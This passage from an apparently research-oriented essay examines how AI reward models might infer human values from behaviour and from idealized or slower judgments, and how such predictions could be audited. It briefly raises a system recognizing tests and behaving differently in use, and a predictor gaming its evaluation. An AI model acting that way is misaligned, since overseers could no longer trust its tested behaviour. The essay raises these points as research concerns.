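
The missing ingredient is what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*: assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody could deduce from observations alone. They connect this to Hume's argument that facts about what is the case don't by themselves imply what ought to be. It also has a Bayesian form. The likelihood of a policy, given a reward, is a sum over all possible planners:

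P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

This can't be calculated without P(p), the prior probability of each way of planning. A drug trial needs a prior too, but a bad one usually loses its influence as more patients are treated. More data may not correct a bad prior over planners, because each rival planner can be paired with a reward so that together they make the same predictions.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of normative assumptions. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than matters of taste. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct an "obvious" error in their data. Gorman and Armstrong think writing out a full list by hand would take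 far too much work.

If a friend walks into a glass door, we conclude that she didn't see it, not that she wanted to hit it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people had little trouble inferring what others wanted and allowing for their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people do this and often reach the same conclusions, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

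This reply leaves their theorem intact but makes the practical problem look easier. If people share assumptions about error, developers may be able to use those assumptions instead of starting from scratch. Rough assumptions can be enough for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The assumption that people mostly take routes they like seems to work well for this purpose.

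But people's assumptions don't always match. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions can also be wrong. For example, lay raters might all assume they would notice dangerous medical advice when they wouldn't.

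Asking people what they want helps, but their answers are also behaviour. An observer who believes a smoker when she says she wants to quit, and so treats her next cigarette as a lapse, has assumed that her words reveal her values better than her smoking does. That assumption is often good, but an observer who assumed the opposite could predict her words and her smoking just as well.

### Predicting behaviour to learn about minds

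*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers often overlook this gap. An *inversion problem* arises when developers want to know about a mental state but have data only on behaviour. Similarly, a submarine's crew wants to know how far away an object is, but sonar measures how long an echo takes to return. The crew uses physics to convert that time into a distance. Designers of algorithms often skip the equivalent step because clicks seem to need no interpretation.

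The main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has been buying only small bags. The pantry detects how quickly they run out and orders larger ones. Its predictions of what he will eat are excellent, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

Something similar may happen on social media. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in which the news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, even after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. Users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The researchers did not find the same pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more deliberately. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These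 results suggest that the feed had learned from users' quick reactions, but it is an assumption that their slower answers were closer to what they valued.

Experts' hurried decisions raise the same difficulty. Developers who automate the reading of x-rays usually train an algorithm on some of the diagnoses radiologists have made and test it on others. They want the algorithm to learn the radiologists' expert judgment, which may differ from what a tired doctor writes down. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. If radiologists tend to make the same mistake, an algorithm that copies it will score better on the held-out x-rays than one that doesn't.

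Baseball is a clear example because the rulebook defines the correct strike zone. That zone is a rectangle, but the one umpires call is an irregular oval, shorter and wider. An algorithm trained on their calls would learn the oval and score well when tested on new calls by the same umpires.

More data of the same kind would only make these predictions more accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing different kinds of behaviour. Clicking on an article is more automatic than finishing it or commenting on it, so a large difference between these behaviours suggests that clicks are a poor guide to preferences. A platform could also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and apply the result to everyone else. A survey might show, for example, that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos more than teenage athletes do. These methods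 can reduce errors but not remove them all, because even careful behaviour is somewhat biased.

A system can also know people's preferences and still not serve them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. The probability that a user watches the whole video is:

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Δ_R is the mismatch between a video and the user's preferences. Δ_p is the mismatch between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on her. Only Δ_R affects how much she benefits. One system had information about both her preferences and the tricks that work on her, and chose the video she was most likely to finish. She finished it 77% of the time, but her average benefit was −2.4, where 0 is the benefit of doing something else. When a system chose the video she would most prefer, she finished it only 46% of the time, but her average benefit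 was about +3. The first system was bound to benefit users less because it chose videos they would finish rather than videos they would prefer. Whether it does net harm depends on the scale the researchers chose for benefits.

### A test that prefers the wrong model

An invented example shows how large the effect on a reward model's score could be. Suppose developers test two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with one rater's choice. In 900 pairs, raters pick the better answer 85% of the time. In the other 100, the worse answer has a hidden flaw, like the advice to take ibuprofen, and raters pick it 80% of the time.

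One model has learned to predict the raters, so it ranks the more popular answer higher in every pair. On average, it matches 765 of the raters' choices in the first group (85% of 900) and 80 in the second, so its expected accuracy is 84.5%. The other model always ranks the better answer higher. On average, it also matches 765 choices in the first group but only 20 in the second, so its expected accuracy is 78.5%. The test therefore gives a higher score to the model that is wrong about 100 pairs than to the one that is right about all 1,000.

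A larger test would make this result more certain. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the model of the raters would lead by about 600 matches instead of 60. Its score is also the accuracy ceiling, so developers might conclude there was nothing left to improve. They wouldn't notice the problem from the agreement rate either, because two raters would agree on 73.9% of these pairs, which is close to the rates in real preference data.

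Log loss, a proper scoring rule, also ranks the model of the raters above the model of the better answer. The model of the raters has a log loss of 0.430 if it is calibrated. The model of the better answer has a log loss of at least 0.521 if it assumes that raters make mistakes at the same rate in every pair.

A third model also ranks the better answer higher in all 1,000 pairs, but it expects raters to miss hidden flaws:

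| What the model treats as valuable | What it assumes about mistakes | Accuracy on choices | Log loss | Pairs in which it values the better answer more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The popular answer | Random slips | 84.5% | 0.430 | 900 |
| The better answer | Random slips at one rate | 78.5% | 0.521 | 1,000 |
| The better answer | Random slips and missed flaws | 84.5% | 0.430 | 1,000 |

The models in the first and last rows make identical predictions about every rater's choice, so no scoring rule applied to those choices can tell them apart. But their rewards differ on the 100 flawed pairs. A chatbot trained with the first model's rewards would learn to give flawed answers, and further optimization could make those answers more common, while one trained with the last model's rewards would learn to avoid them.

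To justify the last model, developers need evidence that the raters missed the flaws, rather than noticed them and considered them unimportant. Clicks don't provide that evidence, but judgments from people who have had time to check the answers might, if developers are willing to treat those judgments as closer to what the raters value.

The usual assumption that mistakes are random slips fails badly here. Schwarzer and colleagues summarize earlier proofs that the standard model of noisy choice reliably leads to the right behaviour only if people choose the best option more often than any other. The raters do this in 900 pairs but not in the other 100. The proofs also show that, where actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

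### What extra assumptions buy

Researchers can learn how behaviour relates to goals by observing people whose goals they already know. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so nobody has to write down a planner. They prove that, with enough data, the method makes the best possible inferences if people behave the same way during training and use. In robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

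This method can have a real held-out test, because researchers know the correct reward for each new task. Such examples are much harder to get for a person's own values. People may make different kinds of mistakes when choosing a career than when moving a block to a target, but to check this, researchers would have to know what a person really wanted from a career.

Another approach is to make raters behave more like the assumed planner. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Participants learned these values, then compared short stretches of driving. They could judge a stretch by its *partial return*, the points it collected, or by its *regret*, how far it fell short of the best possible driving.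 A driver who collects a coin while heading away from the destination may do well on partial return but badly on regret.

Showing participants the relevant figure for each stretch, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices towards the intended measure. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly increased the use of partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly increase the use of regret in the basic game. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. When participants trained in one game and then judged another, the training on partial return carried over but the training on regret did not.

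In most cases, the researchers also learned better rewards from the adjusted choices. The exception was training on partial return. Participants' choices then fitted the assumed model more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good driving less often than rewards learned from untrained participants' choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns. They could detect the problem only because they had set the correct rewards themselves.

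Training of this kind also can't give raters knowledge they lack, such as the danger of combining ibuprofen with the patient's other drugs.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use stronger assumptions to design a short "driver's test" for a robot's values. They call a robot exactly aligned if its behaviour is always optimal under the human's reward function, and approximately aligned if it never falls short of the optimum by more than a set amount. They assume that the robot is rational and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features:

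R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here s is a situation, each φ measures one of its features, and each w is the weight that the human or robot gives to that feature. The human and robot can differ only in their weights. Learning which of two paths the robot prefers rules out some combinations of weights it might have. The robot passes if it would act optimally by the human's standards under every remaining combination.

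In one small world, the human gives 50 points to the goal, −1 to an ordinary square and −50 to water. Two questions are enough to test whether a robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and crossing ordinary squares to crossing water, as it must to pass. In a driving simulation, one six-question test that used a simulated human's preferences classified every robot correctly. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

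Brown and colleagues also proved that two queries can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments. Each query is much more demanding than an ordinary question, because it reveals everything the robot would do in an environment the tester designed for the purpose. The tester must also know the human's reward function exactly. If she has to infer it from people's choices, she again has to assume something about their mistakes.

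The shared list of features is also a strong assumption. If it covers warmth and clarity but leaves out drug interactions, the test can't check whether the robot gives any weight to drug interactions. Brown and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for new features when it can't explain a person's choices, but this wouldn't help if the person had also missed the interaction.

Testers who assume the robot is rational can infer its behaviour in new situations from a few answers. If they can only ask what it would do in particular situations, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently when the same situation comes up again. More generally, a system that can recognize a test may behave differently in use.

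## Idealized judgments: is there a fact to predict?

Since developers can't identify raters' values from their clicks, they could aim instead for the judgment raters would give if they knew about the drug interaction, and perhaps if they had more time or were calmer. Philosophers have studied this idea for decades, mostly as an account of what makes something valuable, and AI researchers later adopted it as a possible goal for a machine. But a system can predict such a judgment only if a definite one exists.

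### Versions of the better judge

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces many modern accounts to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her.

In 1952, Roderick Firth described an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical person who knows every non-moral fact, imagines them all vividly, has no stake in the outcome, and is calm and consistent, but is otherwise normal. In his account, an act is right if this observer would approve of it.

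Peter Railton's *ideal advisor* (1986) is a version of the person herself who has full information about her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Railton asks what the advisor would want her actual self to want, because the two can need different things. A patient who knew every drug interaction would not need the leaflet in the packet, but she would want her actual self to read it. Michael Smith's version (1994) also requires the advisor's desires to fit together into a justifiable whole. He expects all fully rational people would agree about what to do in the same circumstances.

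David Lewis (1989) required less idealization. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. To value something, for Lewis, is to want to want it, so a smoker doesn't value a cigarette if she craves it but wishes she didn't.

John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium* (1971) is the state in which a person's judgments about particular cases fit her general principles. She reaches it by comparing the two and repeatedly revising whichever she trusts less. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

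In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity. He defined coherent extrapolated volition as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. A machine that followed it would act mainly where these extrapolated wishes agree.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wanted a definition precise enough to state mathematically. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form, in which the utility of a possible world is how good someone would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) specifies one such process. The basic idea, explained in the post that introduced it, *formalizing value extrapolation*, is to take a digital emulation of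 a person's brain, put it in a hypothetical environment with vast computing power, and adopt whatever values the emulated person eventually settles on.

| Proposal | What it improves | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Knowledge, imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | Ordinary human nature |
| Railton's ideal advisor | Information and reasoning | The person's own psychology and circumstances |
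| Smith's ideal advisor | Information, reasoning, coherence of desires | The person's circumstances, though not all her desires |
| Lewis's disposition to value | Imaginative acquaintance with the option | People's dispositions as they are now |
| Rawls's reflective equilibrium | Coherence, and familiarity with rival principles | A starting set of judgments, each open to revision |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowledge, speed, character, time spent growing up together | Present-day humanity as the starting point |
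| Christiano's emulation | Time, computing power, any company the person creates | One brain at one moment |

### Comparing every possible life

Full information sounds modest when it amounts to one fact about ibuprofen. An ideal advisor needs far more, because she has to say how a whole life should go. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. The objection runs roughly as follows:

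1. What is good for a person is what she would choose if she knew what each life open to her would be like.
2. A description can't convey what a life is like from the inside, so she has to live it or imagine it just as vividly.
3. Knowing some lives in this way prevents her from knowing others as they would really be.
4. So nobody could know all the lives and compare them.

The third premise is the least obvious. Someone who remembers a career as a sceptical journalist can't find out what it is like to spend a lifetime in a religious community without ever doubting. She could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next, but she would have to remember them all to compare them, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust the preferences of a person who has just recovered the memories of thousands of lives.

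Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995, about the advisor's authority. *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin 1995) reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Becoming fully informed might change someone so much that her advice loses this connection. Rosati also thought that these accounts identify a person too closely with her current motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them, such as becoming less ambitious. A thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers this second point by saying that ideals can themselves count among a person's motives. That seems right, but it doesn't help if the advisor has lost those ideals in becoming fully informed.

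The best reply to Sobel's argument is to give up the first premise and make smaller comparisons. To judge the back-pain answers, a rater only needs to know about one drug interaction. She can compare two treatments, or even two jobs, without knowing what every possible life is like. But a set of small comparisons may not add up to a complete ranking, and someone still has to decide which facts are relevant to each comparison.

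### Why improve the judge at all?

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) applies even to small comparisons. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be correct even with a flat battery. Subjectivists about value think that a person's desires make things good for her, so on their view her desires have nothing independent to track. Enoch asks what reason subjectivists then have to replace her actual desires with better-informed ones.

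Subjectivists can't just use people's actual desires. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Enoch argues that subjectivists must either accept that the man has a reason to drink petrol or improve on his desires in a way they can't justify. He thinks that getting more plausible answers is not enough justification, because one could construct many different theories that give those answers. People who are unsure whether something is good for them also often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they implicitly believe in independent facts about value.

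Sobel, who by 2009 was defending idealization, replied that information shows a person what she would really be choosing. He compared idealizing to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours and varies the order, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour should win to do this. Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his objection is weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value, as several of the main defenders of idealization do.

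Sobel's reply works well for facts about the options but is harder to extend to calm, empathy or a thousand years of thought. A calm person and an angry one can understand an option equally well and still want different things, so anyone who treats the calm person's preference as the better one needs a further reason. Even if developers can predict both a rater's calm judgment and her angry one, they have no independent standard to show which is closer to her values. If there are independent facts about what is good, even an ideal judge could be wrong about them.

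### The same facts in two orders

Sobel's taster can rinse her mouth between flavours. It may be harder to undo the effect of the first argument a person hears.

Imagine that Nora sits on a hospital's ethics committee and has to decide whether the hospital's chatbot may tell a dying patient a comforting lie when he asks if he will recover. She has no firm view, so she reads two accounts. In one, doctors hid a man's prognosis from him, and his widow never got over his dying without saying goodbye. In the other, a doctor bluntly told a woman that she had weeks to live, and she spent them in terror.

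If Nora reads about the widow first, she concludes that people are entitled to the truth about their own lives. When she then reads about the terrified woman, she blames the doctor's manner and decides that the chatbot should tell the truth gently. If she reads about the terrified woman first, she concludes that medicine exists to relieve suffering. She then blames the other doctors for not foreseeing what their lie would do to the widow, and decides that the chatbot may lie if the lie will distress nobody.

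Either way, Nora ends up knowing the same facts. She hasn't contradicted herself, she can explain the case that seems to count against her, and rereading both accounts doesn't change her mind. But the two versions of her disagree about a patient with no family who would die happier if he expected to recover.

The order of the evidence makes no difference to a posterior, because the factors multiply. In the drug trial, the longer theory started at odds of 1 to 4, and the results were eight times as probable under it. Suppose those results came in two batches, favouring it by factors of 2 and 4. Taking the smaller factor first moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:2 and then to 2:1. Taking the larger first moves them from 1:4 to 1:1 and then to 2:1. Order does matter for Nora, because the first case changes how much weight she gives the second.

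Nora is invented, but psychologists have found effects of this general kind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that the order and wording of survey questions change people's answers, and that people often value an option more highly after choosing it. This happens most when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, as Nora's were. Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems help form the preferences they are supposed to serve. A system that chose which account Nora read first could determine her conclusion and then predict it perfectly.

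A defender of idealization could say that a fully informed Nora would also know that the other order leads to a different judgment. But that wouldn't tell her which order to trust, because each version of her could think a vivid story had misled the other. The two might agree after talking, though the outcome could depend on who spoke first.

Further cases might also bring them together, as more data brings together Bayesians with different priors. The definition of reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee this, but it is reasonable to expect it on some questions. It is hard to think of any order of presenting true facts that would lead most people to recommend ibuprofen to the patient with back pain. So whether there is a single idealized judgment may depend on the question.

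### Too many ideal selves

Even without differences in order, a person's desires may be compatible with several ideal selves. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) imagines an agent called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. Her ideal self might be a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology investor. It might also be an eco-terrorist, if she would find that life meaningful and enjoy the company of the other terrorists. Information rules out some options, such as becoming a famous athlete for someone who would hate the training and scrutiny. But it also adds options she had never considered, so it may leave her with more to choose from.

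One way to choose among these selves is to favour the one closest to the actual Greenie. Horne doubts that this would give a unique answer, because closeness might depend on how many of her values survive, how strong they are or how long she has held them. Favouring closeness also conflicts with the reason for idealizing, which was that her actual self is often mistaken.

Another way is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose there are 100 of them, with these rankings:

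| Ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Eco-terrorist | Climate scientist | Marine biologist |
| 35 | Marine biologist | Climate scientist | Eco-terrorist |
| 25 | Climate scientist | Marine biologist | Eco-terrorist |

If the option with the most first choices wins, Greenie should become an eco-terrorist, although 60 of her ideal selves consider that the worst option. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, climate scientist wins with 125 points, against 95 for marine biologist and 80 for eco-terrorist. Someone has to choose the voting rule and decide how many ideal selves of each kind there are.

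Horne prefers to let the actual person decide which ideal self to give authority to. This produces an answer that other people could observe. But the unimproved Greenie makes that decision, and there is no further fact about which ideal self she ought to have chosen.

Different people may also reach different idealized judgments. A forecaster could make a separate prediction for each person, just as a reward model can predict how different raters will vote. Disagreement is a bigger problem for Smith, who expects rational people to converge, and for anyone who wants a single target called "human values". Yudkowsky would rely on whatever agreement remains. That is cautious, but it leaves open what a system should do about questions on which people would still disagree after any amount of reflection, and some of those questions are urgent.

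### Definitions that can be worked through

Nobody observes a posterior either, but once people have chosen the theories, prior and likelihood, the definition fixes one answer. In the two-theory drug trial, anyone can calculate it by hand. Most of the idealizations are far less specific. Firth, Railton, Smith and Lewis describe the conditions for a good judgment without giving a procedure for producing it. Rawls describes a procedure, but doesn't say how much weight to give a principle when it conflicts with a case. Yudkowsky also left most details of the extrapolation unspecified.

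Christiano's 2012 proposal is much more exact. The brain data and the simulated computer are both mathematical objects, so if the program finishes, it has one output. An AI could reason about what the program would probably produce without running it. Christiano thought this was the first precise specification of a goal that wasn't obviously terrible, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

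The discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation* shows that a precise definition can guarantee little. One commenter imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody could in practice recover the original, and having the program begin by searching for data that match the code. The definition would still fix the same answer, but an AI couldn't learn anything about that answer from the definition alone. Another commenter worried that an emulated person shut away for years with a single question might become resentful or mentally ill. Christiano replied that she could create pleasant surroundings and colleagues, but conceded that her values might change in other ways. For instance, she might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter when she realized that she was one. His reply prompted the objection that the process could be chaotic,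 because she would have to build her environment from scratch and her early decisions could affect later ones.

A posterior also depends on its prior, but in the drug trial a small change in the prior makes only a small difference. Raising the longer theory's prior from 20% to 21% raises its posterior from 66.7% to 68.0%. By contrast, nobody knows whether a brain scan made five minutes later would lead to nearly the same values or to very different ones.

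A variant of Christiano's idea can be tried on small cases. In *implementing our considered judgment*, a person has a few days to answer a question and can consult an oracle, J, which instantly gives her considered judgment on any other question. Let R[J] stand for the answers she gives with J's help. J is her considered judgment if consulting it leaves its answers unchanged:

J = R[J]

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J can answer at random with set probabilities, but there may be more than one.

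Some questions have only one consistent set of answers. To find out whether White can win from a chess position, the person asks J about each position that could follow. She can judge a checkmate for herself, so if positions can't repeat, working backwards from the end of the game fixes every earlier answer. If positions can repeat, the answers for a loop of positions may support one another, whatever those answers are.

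Moral questions can easily form loops. Suppose Nora decides whether the chatbot should always tell the truth by asking J whether honesty matters more than relieving suffering, and decides that second question by asking J the first. Her answers will match J's if J's answers are both yes or both no. They will also match if J's answers are yes with any probability, as long as it is the same for both questions.

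Giving Nora some independent judgment helps, but not always enough. Suppose that one time in ten she ignores J and says yes with probability 0.6. If she otherwise asks J once and accepts its answer, the only solution is a 60% chance of yes. But suppose she asks J three times and follows the majority. If p is the probability of yes for both questions, it has to satisfy:

p = 0.06 + 0.9 × (3p² − 2p³)

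This has three solutions:

| Chance that J says yes | Chance that Nora says yes after consulting J | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 0.26 |
| 47% | 47% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.18 |

The proposal includes something like a held-out test. A predictor plays the part of J, and 1% of the time the person answers the question herself, with the predictor's help. In Nora's case, all three versions of J would pass, because each forecasts her answers with exactly the right probability. A developer who selected for the lowest log loss would choose the 95% version, because it makes Nora most predictable. The post mentions a more extreme case, a virus-like answer that leads the person to give that same answer to every question. It replies that people could examine their own reasoning closely enough to catch such failures.

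Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a similar process. A person consults a machine that perfectly imitates what she would do if she could consult such a machine, and so on. Limiting the number of levels removes the circularity. With three helpers for each person and two levels of helpers, thirteen people could carry out a small version in an afternoon. Their answer would be definite, but it wouldn't show what a thousand levels would produce, or whether that would be better. As *implementing our considered judgment* notes, a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. Unlike her, adults know to ask how they should approach a question, but that may not be enough.

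An idealization can therefore fix a single answer if it specifies the person, the information, the procedure and when to stop, and has no loops. For example, there is a single answer, or at least a single probability, for what a particular rater would say after ten minutes with a pharmacist, and researchers can run experiments of that kind. An idealization that gives her full information and unlimited time doesn't fix a single answer. Choosing a procedure is somewhat like choosing a prior, but a prior usually matters less as data accumulate, while further reflection could increase or decrease the procedure's effect.

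### Probabilities over several endpoints

If reflection can lead to several places, a system could give each of them a probability. Suppose Nora reads ten accounts instead of two. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and a system predicts that in 70% of them she would end up in favour of always telling the truth. This claim about frequencies is either true or false. If researchers could run Nora many times from the same starting point, they could use a proper scoring rule to test the system's forecasts on orders it hadn't seen. They would have to decide whether to count all the orders equally, since a different weighting might turn 70% into 40%.

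It is much less clear what a 70% chance that Nora really values truth-telling above comfort would mean. The posterior probability of 2/3 for the longer theory expressed uncertainty about which theory was true. If one of them is true, results from more patients should push that probability towards 0 or 1, whereas more runs of Nora would only improve the estimate of the 70%. Unless something other than her reflection makes one of the endpoints correct, there is nothing left to find out, and the 70% describes how her possible judgments divide.

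The difference affects what a cautious system should do. If it is unsure which drug theory is true, it can wait for results from more patients before recommending a treatment. But if it treats the split among Nora's endpoints as the same kind of uncertainty, it could keep simulating her and still be at 70% when the patient asks whether he will recover.

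## Tests of predicted considered judgments and of later values

If a system predicts what a rater would say after talking with a pharmacist for ten minutes, researchers can arrange the conversation, ask her afterward, and score the prediction. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes human values as roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". A considered judgment has had at least some of that correction. The main obstacle is that careful deliberation takes far longer than a click, so people can do it for only a small share of the cases a system handles.

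### Auditing a random sample

Suppose developers have 10,000 pairs of medical answers and a system that predicts which answer people would prefer after checking both. They could test it like this:

1. The system gives a probability for every pair.
2. The developers choose 400 pairs at random, in a way the system can't foresee.
3. For each chosen pair, a person deliberates for a set time with set materials, then gives a judgment without seeing the prediction.
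4. The developers score the 400 predictions with a proper scoring rule and average the scores.

*Human in the counterfactual loop*, an early post on supervising autonomous machines, builds the same idea into everyday operation. Whenever the machine needs a human decision, there is a small random chance, perhaps 1 in 100,000, that it consults a person, who can take as long as she likes. Whether or not it consults her, it predicts what she would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. The predictor can't tell which cases will reach her, so it can't predict well only in those cases. This removes one way of gaming a test, but according to the post, the machine as a whole still has to cooperate with supervision.

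The post also proposes a useful comparison between a machine and people, who often make decisions quickly or under pressure. Testers could record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate on it at length, and see whether the machine or a person on the spot had better predicted the result of that deliberation.

Random selection makes the sample's average score an unbiased estimate of the average over all pairs. If n of the N pairs are audited, each pair has an n/N chance of being selected and, if selected, a weight of 1/n in the sample average. Its expected weight is therefore n/N × 1/n = 1/N, the same as its weight in the average over all pairs. This is true regardless of how the system works or which pairs are hard.

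The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the developers know them. They then divide each score by its pair's chance of selection:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum over audited pairs of (score / chance of selection)

If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs concern drug interactions, the developers might audit 200 of those and 200 of the rest. Suppose the system is right on 70% of the audited drug pairs and 90% of the others. Drug pairs are a tenth of the total, so the weighted estimate is 88%. The plain average of 80% is too low because it gives them half the weight.

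Without known selection probabilities, the estimate can be badly wrong, and more data won't fix it. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's curiosity. They tested a mild version of this on PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every chatbot response, so the true averages are known. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then treated the sample as random. The correlation between a response's rating and its selection was only about 0.03, but the estimates were biased, and the bias remained as the sample grew. The 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true one far less than 95% of the time.

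Audits can also correct the average prediction. Suppose the system predicts that people would reject 12% of the chatbot's answers after checking them. For 400 randomly audited answers, it predicted 11%, but people rejected 15%. Adding the four-point error to the overall prediction gives an estimate of 16%. This method, *prediction-powered inference*, removes the system's average error even if its predictions are poor, and good predictions make the estimate more precise. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes similar methods for studies that combine people's answers with a language model's. The correction doesn't show which unaudited predictions are wrong, so it is more useful for surveys than for a chatbot answering one patient.

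### What 2,000 hours would buy

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a research organisation's page on an early project of this kind, supposes that one careful judgment could take five hours. At that rate, 400 audits take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. If the system turns out to be right 85% of the time, the standard error is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.018

That is 1.8 percentage points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 81.5% to 88.5%. Halving its width would take 8,000 hours.

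This is enough to settle some questions that clicks can't. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 100 of which had a hidden flaw, two reward models made identical predictions about raters' clicks, although one favoured the popular answer and the other the better answer. Suppose people who have checked both answers choose the better one 95% of the time. The model that favours the better answer would match 95% of their judgments and the other only 86%. This nine-point difference would be about six standard errors with 400 audits, and about two even with 50.

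Rare failures are much harder to find. If a serious failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in 400 independent audits is (1 − p)^400, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/400, or 0.75%. Developers who see no failures can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.75%. A system that makes a million judgments a day could still have nearly 7,500 serious failures a day. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 audits without a failure, which would take 150,000 hours. If one answer in 1,000 contains an invented citation, as in an earlier example, 400 audits have a 67% chance of including none of those answers. Developers can audit suspicious cases more often, but only if they know what makes a case suspicious.

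If each deliberation were shortened to ten minutes, 400 audits would take 67 hours, but they would measure only how well the system predicts ten-minute judgments. It would take an experiment to find out whether five-hour judgments are much different.

### Quick answers and slow answers

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, made an early direct attempt to predict slow judgments. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two kinds of question. People had to answer estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They could search online for the political questions, which were about whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true.

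Each person gave a probability three times. On estimation questions, they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, 60 more to change it, and then another 180. On political questions, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The slow judgments therefore took at most about four minutes on estimation questions and eight minutes on political ones.

The algorithms trained on a mixture of quick, medium and slow answers and had to predict slow answers they had not seen. The score was the squared difference between the predicted and actual answers, so lower is better. If someone settled on 90% and the algorithm had predicted 70%, the error was 0.2², or 0.04. The average errors were:

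| Prediction of the slow answer | Estimation questions | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer, given whether the claim was true | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm was moderately better than always guessing 50% on estimation questions and only slightly better on political ones. The third row shows that predicting people's judgments is different from answering the questions correctly. A predictor that was given every correct answer, and predicted that people would reach it too, did much worse than one that always guessed 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong even after taking their time. A system that correctly identifies ibuprofen as dangerous for the patient could make the same mistake when predicting what raters will conclude after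 ten minutes.

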